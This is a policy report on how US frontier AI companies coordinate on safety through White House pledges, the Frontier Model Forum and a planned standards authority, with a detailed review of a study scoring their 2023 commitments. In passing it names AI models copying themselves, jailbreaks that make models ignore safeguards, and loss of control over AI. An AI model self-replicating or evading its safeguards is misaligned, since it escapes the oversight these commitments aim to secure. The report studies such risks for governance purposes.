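# Industry bodies and voluntary commitments as coordination among US AI companies

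## The companies, their agreements, and the difference between practices and pace

Since July 2023 the leading US AI companies have entered a series of joint arrangements on safety. They have made promises to the White House under two presidents, founded a trade body, signed an agreement to share information about threats, and begun planning an authority to write standards for them. No law required these steps. For three years the arrangements dealt with how companies test, secure and release their models. In the summer of 2026 staff and chief executives of several of the companies began to argue together for limiting how fast the models improve, which is a harder step.

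### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The American ones in late 2026 are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). In December the White House listed SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in xAI's place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Microsoft helped to found the trade body but did not sign the accord.

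Each developer has reason to fear slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A pause of weeks can hand the lead to a rival, and customers, researchers and investors tend to go where the best model is. The sums at stake are large. By Basu's account, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

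*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes the same problem, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help set the pace at their companies.

### Who promises what to whom

In a pledge to government, companies promise a public authority that they will behave in certain ways. The first White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 are both pledges of this kind. They are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no statute or contract obliges a company to keep. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has little force beyond that. Officials can remind a company of its promise or embarrass it, but the pledge itself gives them no penalty to impose.

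Some cases are similar to this one but not quite the same. A government may make a request without companies signing anything. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access to advanced models before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. Companies may also sign a text that no government wrote. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which came from the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

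An industry body is an organisation that competing companies fund and govern to pursue shared aims. Its members promise one another to pay, send experts and take part, and it has only the authority over them that they choose to give it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023, and pledged to share best practices among themselves and with lawmakers and researchers, as The Star reported in *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). An industry body also gives its members a place to start further cooperation. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet decided in April 2026 to pool information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, they used the Forum to do it, according to the FDD policy brief *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

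A contract among companies is more definite, because each company makes a commitment to the others and can in principle sue over a breach. The nearest example is the agreement that all of the Forum's members have signed to help them exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates it to 28 March 2025. The Forum also calls the sharing "voluntary", so the agreement seems to give companies a way to share information without obliging them to use it.

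A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them, often under a government agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that FINRA oversees the brokerage firms that fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. A public authority therefore backs members' promises to obey the rules.

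Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA and hope to launch it by early 2027. The Information first reported the plan in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that the companies intend to proceed without government oversight and that nobody has yet specified the authority's enforcement powers. So far, the plan meets the part of the definition that concerns writing rules, but it doesn't specify how the authority would discipline companies.

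### Practices and pace

Companies could use any of these instruments to coordinate on practices, meaning how they test, secure, document and release their models. They could also use them to coordinate on pace, a very different kind of agreement about how fast, or how far, they advance or release capabilities.

A shared testing standard is an example of coordination on practices. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one under which companies would submit each frontier model to a standards body up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. If every developer accepted, each would pay for staff and computing time and accept some delay, knowing that its rivals were doing much the same. The standard would not change which company was ahead.

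A careful practice can help a company recruit researchers, which can make up for the burden of adopting it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of their own company's good influence, and it gives no figures, but it is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

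The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The complaint was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Testing requirements that a trillion-dollar company can easily meet could be a heavy burden for a firm of Cohere's size.

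The clearest example of coordination on pace would be an agreement among companies to delay their next training runs. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic acted alone, whereas under an agreement OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would each have promised to wait the same six weeks.

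Rough arithmetic shows the value of such a promise. If a company with a lead of three months, or about thirteen weeks, waited six weeks by itself, it would lose nearly half of that lead. A company only six weeks ahead would lose its whole lead. If every company waited, their order would stay the same, so in theory a joint delay affects rank no more than a shared test does.

Companies have more to lose from an agreement to slow development than from one on safety practices. They sell more capable models and use them to attract investors and recruits, so a delay postpones income for all of them even if everyone honours it. Skipping a test saves a company the cost of the test and perhaps a few weeks, but training in secret while its rivals pause gains it all the time they gave up. This makes defection (breaking an agreement for private advantage while others keep it) far more tempting when the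 agreement is about pace. Developers outside the agreement, in China or elsewhere, gain the same time without breaking any promise.

Coordination on practices can overlap with coordination on pace. Anthropic said it delayed because it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. (Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend.) A rule that no company may train a new model until its security reaches a certain level governs practices, but it also stops any company that falls short. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) relies on this overlap. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that this has happened, and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." But the essay also lists common safety standards and limits on the rate of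 progress as separate things for companies to agree on.

One way to tell limits on pace from standards for practices is to ask whether a company that already meets every standard would still have to wait. A security rule would not make it wait, but an agreed six-week delay would. A review before release falls somewhere between, because even a faultless model has to wait for the testers to finish, which can take up to thirty days.

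Sorted in this way, the main events since 2023 fall mostly on one side:

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make joint safety commitments to the White House (practices).
- 26 July 2023: Four companies announce the Frontier Model Forum (practices).
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces its members' information-sharing agreement (practices).
- June 2026: A presidential order encourages 30 days of government access before release (practices).
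- July 2026: 1,171 employees ask Washington to support tools for pacing automated AI development (pace).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower development; the heads of rival companies voice support (pace).
- 24 September 2026: The Information reports the plan for a standards authority (practices).
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (practices).
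- 30 November 2026: Anthropic discloses its training delay (pace, one company alone).
- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories accept dates for hiring auditors and setting controls (practices).

The entries on pace are a petition, a public appeal and one company's decision about its own work. None is a promise between developers to slow down. The employees who signed the July statement said this was partly because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

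### Four questions for any arrangement

A presidential accord and a contract between rivals are hard to compare directly. Asking the same four questions about each helps: whether it sets a common rule, whether others can see if companies follow it, whether a company faces consequences for breaking it, and whether the agreement is lawful.

Companies can sign the same agreement and still promise different things. On 3 December 2026 the accord's signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement carried by The Jerusalem Post. If each company writes its own minimum, their commitments have little in common beyond the deadline. A common rule specifies what every signatory must do and how to measure it.

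It is easier for outsiders to check when a model goes on sale than to check a training run, which takes place inside a company's own systems. As the specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations note, outside evaluators get access only at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A company that had broken a promise would therefore have some control over who could find out. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors to check periodically whether their controls work as stated. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to models and to the process of building them. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the institutions they oversee. Amodei thinks this access is what would make a promise about pace verifiable.

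The penalty for a breach may be formal or informal. FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it. The accord, whose terms Basu summed up as "police yourselves", has no comparable penalties, so a company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some staff and customers. That risk may be enough to protect a testing standard, since a company gains little by evading a test. But it may not restrain pace at all, because a company would gain far more by pulling several months ahead of every competitor.

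Because these companies are competitors, their agreements are horizontal, the kind that receives the closest scrutiny under antitrust law. A promise to withhold a better product is more suspect on its face than a promise to test products in the same way. Amodei conceded in September that some of the coordination that would matter most for pacing is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

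Government support would affect the penalty as well as the law, because a state that orders or supervises a rule can also punish those who break it. The companies disagree about how much government involvement they want. By July 2026 Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had each published a plan, and all three plans favoured independent testing before release and a single body to set standards (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, 2026). They differed on how much power the federal government should have, with Amodei asking for a federal agency that could block a release. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

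## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. Nine more companies signed over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for public evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments, and found it for roughly half of the points they checked.

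### The eight promises

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), fills only a few pages. In it the companies promise the following:

1. Red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Staff and outside experts will test every major new release, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
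2. Information sharing. Companies will work toward telling each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model, so companies will restrict access to staff whose jobs require it and run a programme to detect threats from insiders.
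4. Outside reporting of flaws. Companies will offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses, or add AI systems to the bug bounty programmes they already run.
5. Marking of AI-made content. Companies will develop watermarks or records of origin for sound and images, and tools for checking whether their own system made something.
6. Public reports on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
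7. Research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Companies also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children.
8. AI for "society's greatest challenges". Companies will develop and deploy frontier systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and will support education about AI.

The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. They therefore exempted every model then on the market. On a strict reading, they also exempted any later model that only matched that frontier, so a company that trailed the leaders would have promised almost nothing. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), issued that September for the second group of signatories, extended these commitments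 to any model more powerful than the signatory's own current best.

The September text is also looser in places. Companies have to look for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they share information only as far as privacy law and their contracts allow.

In both versions, the companies intend their promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither version specifies whether a state law or a foreign one, such as the European Union's AI Act, would count.

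All eight commitments deal with practices, and none limits how fast a company may develop or release its models. The eighth, if anything, favours speed, since it commits companies to "develop and deploy" frontier systems. The red-teaming commitment sets no minimum length for the tests and specifies no result that would hold back a release. A company could find a serious danger, describe it in its public report and launch the model the same week without breaking the red-teaming or reporting commitments. The White House said in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the commitments include no safety test that a product must pass. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published at the time by the research group GovAI, listed principles for deciding on a release among the notable omissions. Companies first promised to set stopping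 points in 2024, at a summit in Seoul.

The clause that matters most for later cooperation is in the second commitment, where signatories promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, four of the seven companies unveiled the Frontier Model Forum. The clause also allows companies to use such a forum to share information about "advances in frontier capabilities". They would need this information to coordinate on pace, because a developer can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down if it doesn't know how far they have got. But the clause only permits this exchange, so companies could join a forum that never attempted it.

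### Who signed

The companies signed in three waves:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- July 2024: Apple, which signed on 26 July according to GZERO Media's *Apple signs Joe Biden’s pledge*.

Only seven companies signed in the first wave, but researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought they included most of the companies capable of building the strongest models (CNAS (2023)). The second wave was more mixed. It included Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, so promises about guarding a frontier model's weights were less relevant to their businesses.

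xAI is the important absence. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that nobody publicly identified Musk's company as a signatory, and that it is unclear whether the White House ever asked. Three years later xAI did sign the Trump administration's accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, recorded. The accord's other five signatories had all made the 2023 commitments too.

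### Why a company might keep its word

The administration attached no penalties to the commitments and appointed nobody to check them. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Reputation, the prospect of a stricter law, and existing law against deceiving consumers still gave signatories some reason to keep their commitments.

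Reputation can hold companies to their commitments only if outsiders can see when one is broken. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, doubted from the start that reputation would be enough, arguing that many technology companies had failed to keep voluntary pledges before (KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards*). The sixth commitment obliges companies to report on their models, but no clause obliges them to report on how they are keeping the other seven, so outsiders had to ask. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office to ask about the company's progress, and a press officer promised an answer by the following Tuesday. A company that can choose when and how fully to answer such a letter runs little risk of embarrassment.

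The prospect of a law gave companies a stronger reason to make and keep commitments in 2023, because a mild promise might help them avoid or shape something harsher. Biden's officials encouraged this thinking by describing the July commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September the White House called them a "bridge to government action". KSL reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was planning legislation. The companies were also aware that laws might follow. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* quotes the observation that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable systems.

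The commitments could also reduce the pressure on lawmakers to regulate. GovAI's analysts left open whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Legislators who believe that the companies are already behaving well have less reason to act, and their inaction would give the companies less reason to keep it up.

A federal agency could punish a broken promise only through consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that a company that fails to keep a public commitment could face action under that section. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already applied the section to some broken public promises, and had warned that it was watching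 what generative AI companies told the public.

To bring a deception case, the FTC would need a definite statement and conduct that contradicts it. It could more easily act against a company that publicly claims to restrict its weights to certain staff but leaves them open to everyone than against one that has committed "generally" to advancing privacy. The more precisely a company describes its safeguards, the easier it is to accuse of deception, so the law may reward the vague statements that make the commitments so hard to check. Enforcement also depends on whether the agency's leaders, who change with the administration, are willing to act.

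### After the change of administration

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stand by their promises to the outgoing president. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia plainly reaffirmed the pledge, Nvidia by saying that its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the new government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and FedScoop printed no answer from the remaining seven. The other companies' silence on the pledge doesn't prove that they had dropped it, but it suggests that they felt little obligation to say whether they would keep it.

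Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after taking office in 2025, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the companies' commitments. These may still be formally in effect, since no president can cancel a company's own promise and the end date depends on regulation. However, they lost the support of Biden's White House, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and their text is now on an archived government website.

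Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted to FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. A strict federal law also seemed less likely for a time, so any promise made partly to influence such a law lost some of its purpose. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how companies that had spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" changed their position, and it calls the resistance to basic accountability for AI companies "greater than ever". The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its judgement represents one side of the argument. By the summer of 2026, several chief executives were again publishing plans for regulation.

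### What the first reviews found

On the first anniversary of the commitments, the AI newsletter Transformer called adherence "patchy" (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates companies' safety work. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bug bounty programmes but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. These programmes arguably still complied because the commitments were so loosely worded.

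Stein-Perlman also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking skills, which might be a precursor to self-replication. This is a fairly clear shortfall, and anyone could spot it because self-replication is one of the few specific items the commitments name.

MIT Technology Review questioned the seven original signatories, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reports. The companies' own accounts were more favourable. In November 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reported that companies said they were working to fulfil the pledges, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

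### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues tried to replace such impressions with a count. They divided the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and applied them to each of the sixteen companies, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it was doing what the passage described. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team settled disagreements.

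The promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it" became one of the thirty indicators. To earn the point, a company had to show that it restricts access to the weights themselves, not just to code or data. OpenAI earned it by describing AccessManager, a service that controls who inside the company can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not earn it because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically connect them to the weights. A safety framework is a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will require. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Amazon. Google and Microsoft also earned the point, so three of the sixteen companies passed based on evidence.

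OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average for the sixteen companies differs slightly between published versions of the study: 52% on the journal's web page, 54% in the paper's abstract, and 53.3% in its results section. The last figure matches the detailed score table, which adds up to 256 points out of 480.

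Scores varied widely from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking of AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

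The study's best-known result is an average score of 17% for security of model weights, with eleven companies at zero. The results section instead gives 22.9%, because the score table credits Palantir with all three points by default. As far as the researchers knew, Palantir does not develop frontier models. Counting it as a zero lowers the average to 17% and raises the number of zeros from ten to eleven. The average is low either way. Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Apple are among the companies with no points, and the best performers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, earned two out of three.

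The 92% score for marking AI-made content is misleadingly high because half of the signatories did not make models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave each of them full marks. Those eight companies received a total of 32 points for a commitment that didn't apply to them. Excluding these points and Palantir's three points, along with the corresponding questions, lowers the overall average to just under 50%.

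Companies could also satisfy the forum clause with one easy step, joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. All sixteen belonged to it and received the point. The researchers separately checked whether companies shared non-public safety information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

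### Disclosure and conduct

The study scores companies on what they have published, and their conduct may be better or worse than their scores suggest. Anthropic, for example, may well have restricted access to its weights without publishing the statement that would have earned the point. Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about security, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published something on every part of the security commitment. The low score is good evidence that outsiders could not verify the security of most companies' weights, but weak evidence that the weights were unprotected.

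The poor result on outside reporting is harder to excuse. A bounty works only if people know about it, so a company that runs one has good reason to publicize it. The researchers found no bounty covering AI systems at eight of the sixteen companies, probably because most of the eight did not have one.

Scores based on published evidence can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming, two for its published report on the o1 model and one for setting up a network of outside experts to test its systems. Yet Transformer's anniversary review had cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI compressed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. A whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The study's rules did not allow press reports to affect scores, and in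 any case the commitment sets no minimum time for testing. Meta likewise received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

Some of the individual marks are also open to dispute. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. The researchers call that substantial, but on yes-or-no questions with about as many passes as failures, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, as it's hard to decide whether a company has "empowered" a team. Stein-Perlman faulted OpenAI's bug bounty programme for excluding problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for including them. The programme may have changed between the two assessments, though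 the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023. A one-point gap, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore means very little.

The gap between Frontier Model Forum members and the other companies is too large to dismiss in this way. The six companies that were members at the end of 2024 averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers awarded points on two information-sharing questions largely for membership itself. Removing both questions narrows the gap from 34 points to about 30.

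But membership may not be the cause. The six members build the most capable models among the signatories, so more of the questions apply to them. All six also signed in the first wave, so the effect of membership is hard to separate from the effect of signing early. The first wave averaged 69%, and the second, which signed two months later, averaged 45%. Inflection, the only first-wave company outside the Forum, scored 37%. This is only one company, but its score is some evidence that signing early has little effect by itself.

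Later signatories also had less time to publish. This is a weak excuse for the second wave, which had more than fifteen months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Apple had only five months, which may partly explain its 13%.

The study stops at the end of 2024. The closest thing to a later assessment came in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that seven outside reviewers had given nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that existential safety, which includes preventing a loss of control over AI, was the weakest category across the industry. Those grades also rest largely on public documents. Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, and xAI was among the four that did not respond. Because the study used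 different indicators, comparing the two results cannot show whether companies kept the 2023 promises better or worse after Biden left office. Still, the retreat described in the Axios headline counts against any assumption that compliance has steadily improved since 2024.

### Did the pledges change what companies did?

Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their scores don't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. A company that would have tested its models anyway could still get a perfect score for red-teaming. To isolate the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know how the signatories behaved before July 2023, or how a similar company that never signed, most obviously xAI, behaved afterwards.

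Companies received some of the points for things they did before signing. The researchers' automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, and the document cited as evidence dates from 2019. This is a fair way to check whether a company is doing what it promised, but it can't show that the company is doing it because of the promise.

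The scores fit the view that companies mostly did what already suited them. All sixteen published the capabilities of their models, which also helps sell them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology's nature, limitations and effects, which brings little commercial return. Prem Trivedi of New America, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that the pledges were broad and not "game-changing commitments". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of a professional association for privacy specialists, expected companies to keep investing in most of the same areas even if the pledges disappeared, which would mean the pledges were adding little by then.

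There is better evidence for a modest effect on openness. Google published an update on its progress in 2023, Salesforce did so in 2024, and Anthropic built a web page that matches each of its commitments to the actions it has taken. These documents are organised around the White House's list, and the companies probably would not have produced them without it. The pledge may also have hastened the founding of the Frontier Model Forum five days later. But five days is too short to create such a body from nothing, so the founders had probably agreed on it while they were still negotiating with the White House, and the clause may describe a plan they already had.

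The 2023 commitments are therefore a poor guide to whether companies would keep a promise to slow AI development. Most of the pledges covered things that frontier developers had commercial reasons to do, or that demanded little of them, and the companies still left public evidence of keeping only about half. Slowing down would demand much more. The record doesn't show that a promise alone would be enough, though it doesn't prove that companies would break one either, because the government never asked for anything so demanding and never checked whether they did what it asked.

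Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it, so that the next set of promises is easier to judge. They also recommend that commitments suit what each company does, so that a data supplier doesn't get credit for securing model weights it never trained. They suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to clarify what they changed because of it.

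## What the Frontier Model Forum does and what it has changed

The Frontier Model Forum has a director and a small budget, unlike the White House commitments of 2023, which had no organisation to carry them forward. It has published technical guidance steadily, with 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports out by September 2026. By then, a research fund that its founders helped set up had awarded more than $9 million. None of the guidance is binding, and it is hard to find a case where it clearly changed what a member did.

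### Who belongs and how a company gets in

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement that month. Two years later, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the executive director's written testimony to a House subcommittee, listed the same six members.

xAI, now SpaceX's AI arm, is the obvious gap, and Nvidia does not belong either, though both signed the 2026 accord with President Trump. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part in both arrangements. Even a rule that every Forum member followed would leave one American frontier developer free to ignore it.

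A company has to apply to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets these conditions:

- Capability: the company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- Safety record: it must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".
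- Contribution: it must take part in the Forum's workshops and help to pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still pass the capability test. xAI would almost certainly pass, and some Chinese developers might too, based on Amodei's estimate of how far they trail. The absent companies may never have applied, or the Forum may have turned them down.

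The condition about delaying a deployment is the only membership rule that involves slowing anything down, and it requires little. A company can satisfy it with a review process that could hold a model back, even if the process never has. The condition covers releasing models, not training them. The company itself supplies the evidence, and the published conditions mention no later checks on members and no procedure for expelling them.

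If the three-year commitment ran from the founding, the four founders have been free to leave since July 2026. All four still publicly supported the Forum's work in November.

### Board, money and staff

Each member company appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces. The six directors listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are mostly specialists in policy and public affairs. For example, Anthropic's director is its head of global affairs, and OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. All are senior, but judging by their titles, none runs the teams that train models. They could probably commit their companies to a reporting format more easily than to a date for the next training run.

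The founders also promised an advisory board, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*. The Forum now mentions only the executive director and the members' board when it describes its governance, so outsiders seem to have no formal say in how it is run.

The Forum is funded by its members' fees. These totaled $2 million in the first year, when it had four members most of the time, and the annual report lists revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025, when it had six. Both totals are consistent with an equal fee of $500,000 per company. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise $30 billion in 2026, which is 10,000 times the Forum's fiscal 2025 revenue. The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, a fifth of it on legal fees.

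Chris Meserole, the executive director, started in October 2023, and the Forum hired its second employee in March 2024. Its budget is too small to support a large technical staff, so the Forum relies on experts from its member companies. They work in four streams, on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks.

### One brief from start to finish

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and must then decide how much of the results to publish. A detailed report lets other scientists check the test but could also point an attacker to the model's most dangerous abilities. The Forum took up this problem in its biology stream, where experts from inside and outside the member companies meet regularly.

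In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological safety tests, so that companies would at least use the same words for the same kind of test. In March 2025 it followed with advice on disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers:

- Public: 11 items, including the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, results on public benchmarks and the limits of the study.
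- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: four items, including in-depth methods and full threat models, which describe in detail how an attack might unfold.
- Private: specific weaknesses in a model, its training data, and private test sets.

Suppose a company runs a trial to see whether its model helps novices plan laboratory work with a virus. Under the tiers, it would publish that it ran a controlled trial in virology, how much training the participants had, how well they performed, and how serious it judged the risk to be. It would share the full method and the attack scenario only with governments, fellow developers and other trusted contacts. If the trial turned up a prompt that reliably defeated the model's safeguards, the company would tell only those who needed to know until it had fixed the flaw or a set period, such as twelve months,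 had passed.

Members do not have to do any of this. The Forum calls its recommendations "general rather than absolute" and describes them as preliminary thinking across its member firms. Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk, which means a company may move them to another tier depending on what the test found. These eight include the key findings and the names of the models tested. This flexibility makes sense because naming an especially vulnerable model could invite misuse, but it also gives a company with an embarrassing result an accepted reason to say less.

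The footnotes record a disagreement that ended in less disclosure. Testers often enhance a model, for instance with further training, to find out the most it can do. Many experts wanted companies to disclose these enhancements publicly, because knowing about them helps readers interpret the results. The Forum found too little consensus for that and put the information in the second tier. A body that needs broad agreement tends to settle on what its more reluctant participants can accept.

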